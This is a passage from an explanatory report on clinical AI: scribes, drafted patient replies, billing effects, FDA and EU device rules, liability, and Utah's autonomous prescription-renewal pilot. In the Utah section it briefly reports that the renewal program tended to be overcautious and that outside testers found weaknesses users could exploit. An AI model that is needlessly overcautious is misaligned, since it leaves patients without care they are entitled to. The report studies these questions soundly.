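Neither Rotenstein's study nor the Wisconsin trial by Afshar and Baumann established that scribes reduce work after hours. In Rotenstein's study, the reduction was about three minutes and could have been due to chance. The Wisconsin trial at first showed a significant reduction, but the researchers had scaled every day to eight scheduled hours, which distorted some of the data. A clinician with one scheduled hour and four hours of evening paperwork would count as doing 32 hours of paperwork. Once the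 researchers removed the most extreme 3% of observations, the reduction was about 11 minutes and no longer significant. The time saved on notes remained after a similar correction.

### Less exhaustion, for reasons that are unclear

AI scribes seem to improve how physicians feel more than they save time. *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout* surveyed 263 clinicians at six health systems before they received a scribe and again 30 days later. The share with burnout, a state of exhaustion and detachment from work, fell from 51.9% to 38.8%. Rebecca Mishuris, who was senior author on Rotenstein's study, says in Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in Electronic Health Record Use* that the time savings are unlikely to fully explain such changes.

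Physicians may find it less tiring to correct a note than to remember a conversation while typing. Researchers interviewed ten Wisconsin clinicians after the trial, and nearly all said they would be disappointed, or would consider leaving, if the hospital took the software away. Patients interviewed there described their clinicians as more attentive.

Some of the improvement may also come from how researchers measured it. Everybody in these studies knew who had a scribe, and people given a tool they wanted may report feeling better for a while. Time magazine describes another survey whose authors acknowledged that its response rate was low and that enthusiasts may have been the ones who replied. *Subjective and Objective Impacts of Ambulatory AI Scribes* (2026) compared 310 physicians' impressions with their logged time. The vast majority thought they were saving time on notes, but those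 who had been spending unusually long on them saved the most. These larger savings may not all be due to the scribes, because people with an unusually high figure in one period tend to have a lower one in the next anyway.

The two randomised trials are better evidence, and their results agree. In the Lukac trial, DAX Copilot hardly changed the time physicians spent on notes, but physicians who used it reported less exhaustion than the control group. A hospital might reasonably pay for that benefit even if physicians don't finish work earlier.

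### Mistakes in the draft

A scribe interprets the conversation as well as transcribing it. *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* lists three kinds of error that can result: omitting a detail, attributing a statement to the wrong person, and inventing something nobody said.

Suppose a scribe had recorded the visit of the schoolteacher with suspected meningitis. It might shorten "a mild rash when I was six" to "penicillin allergy", losing the detail that makes ceftriaxone safe to give. If her partner mentioned taking leftover antibiotics for his sore throat, the note might say that she took them. It might also add "neck supple", a common phrase in notes of normal examinations, although the physician had found the neck stiff and not said so aloud. The physician could correct these errors immediately, but may find it harder to notice a missing fact than a wrong one,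 especially at the end of a shift.

Physicians in the Lukac trial reported clinically significant inaccuracies "occasionally" with both products. The trial recorded one adverse event, which was mild. At Wisconsin, 7,966 notes scored automatically averaged 4.4 out of 5 for accuracy and 4.0 for bringing information together. Notes with these averages can still include a dangerous mistake about an allergy. Afshar and Baumann also point out that the vendor can change the software without notice, so the scribe may behave differently in week 15 than in week 2. Their hospital checks its data every two weeks for sudden changes.

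A microphone also cannot capture a physical examination, so the physician has to describe the findings aloud or type them in. Time quotes a paediatrician who noted that most visits in the specialty involve physical examinations.

AI scribes can also produce notes that are too long. Adrian Wong (2026), in *AI scribe use associated with reduced documentation time but longer clinical notes*, summarises a study in which clinicians saved a modest amount of time while their notes grew longer. A longer note may be more complete, but it takes every later reader more time to read. The night physician who needs to know when the schoolteacher's headache began may therefore lose some of the time that the evening physician saved. Errors in notes also spread further than they once did, because alert programs and diagnostic language models use the same notes.

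### Drafted replies to patients

Patients can now write to their physicians through online portals, and hospitals have tried using language models to draft the replies. The draft appears with the patient's message, and the clinician can send it, edit it or write a new one.

*AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication* (Tai-Seale et al., 2024) examined 10,679 replies by 122 physicians, 52 of whom received drafts from GPT-4. The median time spent reading each message rose from 26 to 31 seconds among the physicians who got drafts first, and from 21 to 22 seconds in the control group. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI* reports that drafts significantly increased reading time and the length of replies, but did not change the time spent replying. The physicians often kept the pleasantries and rewrote the substance. Some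 liked having a starting point, and others found the tone too nice.

*AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* timed the stages separately and found that clinicians who used the drafts lost the time they saved on writing by starting later. Clinicians who ignored the draft began writing after a median of 34 seconds and then wrote for 88, while those who used a good part of it began after 53 seconds and wrote for 74. The median time for the whole task was practically the same, at 157 seconds without the draft and 153 with it.

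Other hospitals have done slightly better. NYU Tandon's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* reports that drafts saved about 20 seconds per message, though the mental effort of reviewing them may offset this. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of drafted replies. In real use, few clinicians adopted the drafts, nearly all drafts needed editing, and time savings were inconsistent, though many clinicians felt less burdened.

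A draft can slow a physician down if finding and correcting its mistakes takes longer than writing a reply from scratch. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes a team that analysed 146,000 conversations between patients and primary care physicians and compared AI drafts with real answers. The best models would have cut the expected editing by 25% to 26%, according to the urgent-care journal JUCM. This estimate comes from comparing texts, not from measuring clinicians at work. The researchers thought larger gains would require fitting the drafts to each clinician's style.

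Messages are short, which limits how much time a draft can save. The physician still has to read the question, remember or look up the patient, and decide on an answer. If the schoolteacher writes a week after leaving hospital that her headache has returned, typing "please come in today" takes a few seconds. Most of the work is deciding that she needs to come in, and a physician checking a plausible draft about rest and fluids still has to make that decision.

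Drafts may do more to change who replies than to speed up replies. TechTarget reports that, according to researchers, drafts could allow more messages to go to support staff instead of physicians or nurse practitioners. This could reduce physicians' workload even if no reply became faster, provided the staff recognised which messages needed a physician.

### Higher bills

American insurers pay more for office visits billed at higher levels of complexity. Suppose a patient comes in about diabetes and also discusses poor sleep and dizziness from a blood pressure drug. A hurried physician might record only the diabetes. A scribe records all three problems, and the fuller note may justify billing at a higher level for the same care.

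PHTI reports that after one hospital group introduced a scribe, established patients' visits billed at level 4 rose by 7% and those billed at level 5, the highest, rose by 5%. Revenue rose by an average of $1,004 per clinician per month. The revenue figure comes from a case study distributed by the vendor of the scribe, a product called Suki. Rotenstein and colleagues used Medicare's prices to estimate a gain of $167 a month, which they described as a conservative lower bound.

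Some of the extra billing may be correct. In the Wisconsin trial, professional coders helped judge how well the documentation supported the diagnoses on the bill. Notes written with the scribe scored 6.9 out of 10, and notes written without it scored 5.9. If physicians used to leave out work they had done, the old bills were too low. But accurate bills can still raise costs for everybody when insurers have set their prices expecting physicians to leave things out. Axios' *How AI is making health care even less affordable* (2026) reports that the accounting firm PwC forecasts a 9% rise in medical costs for employers' insurance plans next year and names fuller documentation by AI as one of the largest causes.

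Axios reports that hospitals and insurers at the PHTI workshop agreed that billing had become more intensive, so the claim does not come only from insurers, who have an interest in blaming hospitals for rising premiums. Some insurers have responded by automatically paying for a lower level than the physician billed. PHTI warns that this could hurt small and rural practices that never bought a scribe, because they would face the cuts without having had the gains. Both sides are also automating requests for advance approval, which has multiplied the messages between them. One provider at the workshop complained, "my review queue keeps growing".

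### More patients or fewer staff

Whether any of this reduces the need for physicians depends on what happens to the time saved. In Rotenstein's study, visits fell from 28.2 to 26.8 per week among clinicians who adopted scribes and from 26.3 to 24.5 among the others. The scribes made the decline smaller, leaving adopters with 0.49 more visits per week, or 1.7%, than would otherwise have been expected.

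The same data suggest that scribes freed roughly 2% of clinicians' working time. Clinicians with scribes spent 13.4 fewer minutes in the record overall, out of 11.5 hours of work (eight scheduled hours plus 3.5 hours of record work outside them). They saved slightly more than this on notes, but apparently spent some of the saved time on other work in the record, such as checking documentation or answering messages. The extra visits could account for most of the 2%, which would also help explain why work after hours hardly changed.

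At that rate, a group of nearly 60 clinicians would gain about as many visits as one more clinician provides. Even a perfect scribe that eliminated the 2.7 hours of documentation would free at most 23% of the 11.5 hours. That would be a large change, and a health system could use it to see more patients or hire fewer physicians, but existing tools are far from achieving it.

The evidence that AI scribes replace human ones is clearer. Hospitals have long paid people to sit in on visits, or listen remotely, and write the notes. At Wisconsin, after the hospital extended the software to 556 clinicians, the number using a remote human scribe fell from 250 to 35, and the cost of the service fell by $4.4 million. Afshar and Baumann do not report how many scribes lost their jobs or whether they found other work. The people who type up dictated notes had probably lost most of their work there already.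 Before the trial, 39 of the 66 clinicians used the speech-recognition program Fluency Direct, and only 3 listed dictation among their methods.

Replacing human scribes with AI scribes is not necessarily better for the physician. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* describes a human scribe programme at two emergency departments that cut documentation time by 36%, compared with about 10% for the AI scribes in Rotenstein's clinics. The settings differ too much for a fair comparison. A hospital may prefer the software mainly because it costs less and can serve every clinician at once.

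None of these studies showed a health system managing with fewer physicians. Hospitals that use AI to read images are still trying to recruit radiologists, and a health system with patients waiting for appointments could use any hour a scribe saves to see more of them.

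## Who may decide and who answers for the decision

A physician who signs a scribe's note or follows a language model's diagnosis is still responsible for what happens to the patient. American regulators, insurers and courts generally expect a licensed person to make the decision. Their rules may have protected physicians from competition with machines that could do the work, or may exist only because the machines needed supervision.

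### When software counts as a medical device

American law treats software for diagnosis or treatment as a medical device, which often means that the FDA must review it before sale. Since 2016 the law has exempted decision support that meets four criteria. According to FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the agency's current guidance, exempt software must:

1. not analyse medical images, signals such as a heart tracing, or patterns such as continuous glucose readings;
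2. work from medical information such as symptoms, test results and treatment guidelines;
3. make recommendations to a health care professional without replacing or directing that person's judgement;
4. let the professional review the basis of each recommendation, so as not to rely mainly on the software.

For the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that the maker explain in plain language how the program works, what data it relies on and how it performed in studies. The program should also point out missing patient information. MYCIN could have met much of this by displaying its rules. The maker of a language model can describe the model's training and test results, but the model's own explanations are a less reliable basis for review than MYCIN's rules.

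The FDA gives dozens of examples, including these:

| What the software does | How the FDA treats it |
|---|---|
| Warns that a drug conflicts with a recorded allergy | Exempt if the clinician can review the basis |
| Flags low potassium when a clinician orders digoxin | Exempt if the clinician can review the basis |
| Recommends one antibiotic, based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics | Device rules not enforced |
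| Raises an alarm for sepsis | Device |
| Diagnoses the type of meningitis in a child by analysing light measurements of spinal fluid | Device |
| Lists possible diagnoses from an image | Device |
| Makes recommendations to patients, not professionals | Device |

A program that suggests diagnoses from typed symptoms and laboratory values can therefore avoid FDA review. But if its maker intends it for emergencies, such as the schoolteacher's suspected meningitis, it counts as a device, because the FDA thinks a clinician in a hurry has too little time to check the advice and is more prone to automation bias.

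The FDA revised this guidance on 6 January 2026 and corrected it slightly on 29 January. The 2022 version had denied the exemption to software that gave one specific answer instead of several options. The FDA still considers such software a device, but will not enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. The insurer Medmarc calls the revision a significant relaxation (*FDA Overhauls Guidance for Clinical Decision Support*), while the law firm Covington sees no fundamental deregulatory shift (*5 Key Takeaways from FDA’s Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance*, 2026). The change helps makers of programs that give a single diagnosis, but software that reads images, raises urgent alarms or advises patients is still a device.

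The exemption gives companies a good reason to keep a clinician in the decision. A company can often sell a program that advises doctors without FDA review, but it needs review to sell the same program as a replacement for them. The exemption does not specifically protect physicians, because the FDA also counts nurses, pharmacists and physician assistants as health care professionals. The FDA can also authorise a program regulated as a device for autonomous use, as it did with the retinal screening program.

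The European Union's written rules are stricter. Its Medical Device Regulation, adopted in 2017, has no matching exemption for advice that a clinician can review. Software that informs diagnosis or treatment is normally at least a class IIa device, which an independent body must assess before sale. The class is higher if a wrong decision could cause serious injury or death.

### What insurers pay for

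Payment rules can keep a physician involved even where regulators do not require one. Medicare, for example, requires a physician to make the final reading of a scan. A clinic paid per visit also loses money if software makes the visit unnecessary.

A company can avoid insurers by charging patients directly. Doctronic, which renews prescriptions with AI in Utah, charges $4 per renewal and hopes insurance may eventually cover it, according to Medical Economics (2026). Many patients could pay $4 themselves, but few could pay for a hospital stay. Permission to bill also does not guarantee use, as the slow uptake of autonomous retinal screening showed.

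### One patient, two lawsuits

Suppose a program reads the notes on the schoolteacher and ranks influenza first. The physician agrees and sends her home without antibiotics, but she has bacterial meningitis and loses her hearing.

To win a malpractice case in the United States, the patient would generally have to show that the physician owed her care, gave less care than a reasonably careful physician would have, and harmed her as a result. The program's advice is relevant to the second point, but it is a weak excuse here because a careful physician would suspect meningitis in a patient with fever, headache and a stiff neck, whatever the program suggested. If her neck had moved freely and her symptoms had been mild, influenza might have been a reasonable diagnosis, and the physician might win regardless of the program's advice.

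Now suppose the program ranks meningitis first and recommends an immediate antibiotic, but the physician dismisses the advice and sends the patient home. The mistake and the injury are the same as before, but the patient's lawyer can now show the jury a time-stamped warning that the physician dismissed.

Experiments with mock jurors suggest that an AI's findings or advice can affect whether jurors hold a physician liable. In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (Bernstein et al., 2025), participants judged a radiologist who had missed an abnormality on a scan. They sided with the patient more often if an AI had flagged the abnormality than if the radiologist had worked without AI. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) varied whether an AI recommended standard or unusual treatment and whether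 the physician followed the recommendation. Participants judged physicians who accepted advice to give standard treatment more favorably than those who rejected it. Rejecting advice to give unusual treatment did not protect physicians in the same way.

These participants read short summaries, whereas real jurors hear competing experts and deliberate together, so the experiments are better evidence about first reactions than about verdicts. Physicians who expect juries to react like this may accept advice they doubt, which would make it harder to catch the program's mistakes.

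### The hospital and the maker

The schoolteacher could also sue the hospital or the program's maker. She might argue that the maker sold a defective design or failed to warn of a known weakness. A wrong answer does not prove a defect, because even a very good program misses some cases. She might have to show that a safer design was feasible, and American courts have not settled whether software counts as a product for such claims. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that the FDA's strictest form of approval blocks many claims under state law, but few AI programs have gone through it.

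The software's maker can often argue in its defence that it warned the physician, who was supposed to check the advice. That defence largely disappears if no physician reviews the case, so a company that sells autonomous software should expect more of the liability. The European Union's 2024 Product Liability Directive makes claims against makers easier by counting software as a product and not requiring patients to prove that the maker was careless. It covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026.

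Michelle Mello, a professor of health policy and law at Stanford, says in Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* that courts have not worked out who is liable for autonomous prescribing, "mostly because they have not been asked to yet".

In October 2026 the American Medical Association (AMA) proposed dividing responsibility according to each party's authority, information and ability to prevent the harm. Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026) summarises the proposal. Developers would answer for the design, health systems for where and how they use it, and physicians for the judgement they can meaningfully exercise. If a software fault deleted "stiff neck" from the schoolteacher's notes, the developer would be responsible. If the hospital's emergency department had used a program designed for outpatients, the hospital would be.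 The AMA represents physicians, who would benefit from this division, but it seems sensible to hold people responsible for what they can control.

Contracts can undo such a division of liability. Bruce (2026), in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*, reports that the AMA also objects to vendors' indemnification clauses, which can make a hospital or practice pay for a claim against the vendor.

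### Utah's prescription renewals

In January 2026 Utah began an experiment that lets Doctronic's AI renew prescriptions autonomously. Officials authorized it under a 2024 law that lets the state temporarily waive rules for companies testing AI. The pilot covers 192 drugs for long-term conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression, according to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (Mello, 2026).

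To renew a prescription, a patient confirms their identity on a website and answers a chatbot's questions about their medicines and health. The program checks a national pharmacy database for a valid prescription. If it finds no problem, it can approve the renewal and send it to a pharmacy. If it finds one, it transfers the patient to a doctor. It is not allowed to start a patient on a new drug, change a treatment plan or renew a controlled substance.

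The state planned three phases. In the first, a physician approves every renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. In the second, a clinician reviews each one soon afterwards, and in the third, clinicians check only a random sample.

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state in April to suspend the program immediately. The board had learned of the agreement only after it took effect. It argued that every refill requires a clinician to reassess the dose, side effects, interactions with other drugs and whether the drug still works. The state refused the next day. In *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation*, the Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that the program's questions cover the same matters, that medical professionals had examined the plan before launch, and that physicians were still reviewing every renewal.

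After about three months, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. When its program and the clinicians disagreed, Doctronic rated the risk as minor to moderate at most. Outside testers found weaknesses that a user could deliberately exploit. The state did not yet have robust evidence that the program helped patients. According to the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides prepared for the licensing board, clinicians agreed with the program about as often as they agreed with each other, and the program tended to be overcautious.

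These results are encouraging for a supervised program, but they cannot establish that it is safe without supervision. Doctronic planned to have physicians review the first 250 decisions for each class of drug. Even if they found no serious errors, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 1.2%, or 120 in 10,000 renewals. Random checks in the third phase could also miss rare mistakes. If 10 of 10,000 renewals were dangerous and clinicians checked a random 5% of the 10,000, they would have only about a 40% chance of seeing even one dangerous renewal. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group, objects that human review in such pilots becomes occasional instead of continuous.

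In July, Doctronic's executives expected to move to fully automated refills soon. But a licensed practitioner was still authorising every request in early November, according to Tanner (2026) in *States split on regulating AI in medicine*.

Utah has approved other pilots. Legion Health may renew some psychiatric drugs, but must pass the patient to a clinician if it detects suicidal thoughts, signs of mania or pregnancy. In October the state authorised an AI system to issue first prescriptions for acne, with doctors reviewing every case (WBAP's *Can AI Prescribe Medicine?* (2026)). A first prescription is closer to diagnosis than a renewal is, because somebody has to decide whether the patient has acne.

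### How much the rules have held back

Rules explain little of what happened to the early programs. No regulator stopped hospitals from using MYCIN or made English health districts give up the computers that helped diagnose abdominal pain.

American payment rules also cannot explain why radiologists remain in demand in Britain, where most departments using AI say it has not reduced their workload. Regulators have allowed autonomous use when a manufacturer had tested a narrow program and its errors seemed tolerable, as with retinal screening. So far, the rules seem to have been mostly a response to the machines' limits.

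Legal rules are becoming a bigger reason that physicians have not been replaced in tasks a machine can complete. German breast screening required two radiologists even after AI had improved detection, and Doctronic could not have renewed a prescription in Utah without a waiver. Utah is an imperfect test of what happens when such rules are lifted, because the state made physician review a condition of the waiver. The long first phase there may reflect too little evidence, official caution, or both.

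### Licences and bans

States license physicians and the FDA regulates devices, but autonomous software does not clearly belong to either system. Doctronic's executives regard their program as part of the practice of medicine, which would leave its regulation to the states. They would not say whether they had sought the FDA's permission, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). In its guidance, the FDA classes software that makes recommendations to patients as a device, but it has signalled that it does not plan to intervene (Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026)).

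A federal bill introduced by Representative David Schweikert in January 2025 would let AI qualify as a prescriber if the state authorised it and the FDA approved it. The House referred the bill to a committee (ABC News' *Bill Would Allow AI to Prescribe Drugs* (2025)). In July 2026 state and federal laws still limited prescribing to licensed professionals.

The Cicero Institute, a policy group, has written a broader model bill for the states. It would license companies to diagnose, treat and prescribe through AI without a person supervising each case. A company would receive a full licence once its program performed at least as well as a reasonably prudent human provider. Before that, it could hold a provisional licence for two years, and would get one automatically if the state failed to decide within 90 days. The company's medical director, a physician, would not automatically be liable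 for the program's advice. Legislators in Idaho and Iowa introduced earlier versions in 2026, but neither passed.

Nevada and Illinois, by contrast, have barred AI from providing therapy, and several other states were considering similar laws in mid-2026, according to Reason. The AMA accepts that a regulator might authorise an AI system for a defined clinical function, but its policy is that AI cannot be licensed as a physician (AMA's *Who can be licensed as a physician?*). State legislators introduced more than 280 bills on AI in health care in the first half of 2026, and 33 had become law by the end of July.

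### The argument over autonomous use

Supporters mainly cite access and cost. Margaret Busse, who heads Utah's commerce department, told Fortune (2026) that she hopes AI can lower costs and increase access in low-risk care. A patient who cannot get an appointment may run out of blood-pressure tablets, whereas a program is available even at night. Adam Oskowitz, the physician who co-founded Doctronic, expects such software to order routine tests and analyse the results, letting doctors manage thousands more patients. Ezekiel Emanuel and his co-authors also argue that a physician's supervision may make a good program less accurate.

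John Whyte, the AMA's chief executive, responded to the Utah plan by saying that medicine is also about "judgment, context, and accountability". Accountability is the hardest of these for a program to supply. Azra Bihorac, who writes Nonalgorithmic, points out that a state can examine physicians, discipline them and ask them to explain a decision. It can fine a company or take away its licence, but software made the decision. Supporters can reply that an injured patient may care more about compensation than about whom the state disciplines. Doctronic says it has malpractice insurance for its AI, and the Utah agreement preserves patients' right to sue. But Mello noted that the company's terms of service disclaimed liability for harm, and the state later reported changes to the terms to clarify this.

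Opponents also doubt that anyone knows how well such software needs to perform. Brian Anderson, who heads the Coalition for Health AI, asked whether 95%, 80% or 70% accuracy would be good enough for a sepsis program, and said nobody knew. Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, does not oppose AI prescribing but wants it to meet standards as rigorous as those for doctors, who train for years before getting a licence. Supporters could fairly answer that the software should be compared with the care patients actually get, which may include a hurried refill or no refill at all.

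Bihorac's other objection is about trust. A sick person may want to confide in somebody who has also experienced illness and pain, which even an accurate program has not. This objection applies more strongly to the schoolteacher, who is frightened and needs a needle in her back, than to somebody renewing a prescription for a familiar drug. Utah's rules let patients ask for a physician's review, but they do not add physicians to do the reviews.

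Mello thinks the pilot deserves analysis rather than dismissal, partly because most of the drugs carry little risk. She also worries that approving one use will soon lead to many others, and that patients who skip a visit miss a chance for preventive care (Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*). The physician who first prescribed the drug isn't alerted to the renewal, although Doctronic sends the data to a network that many record systems can read (Managed Healthcare Executive, 2026). To weigh these losses against the benefits, the state would need to count both the patients who avoided running out of tablets and those whose rising blood pressure or new symptom a physician would have noticed at the visit.
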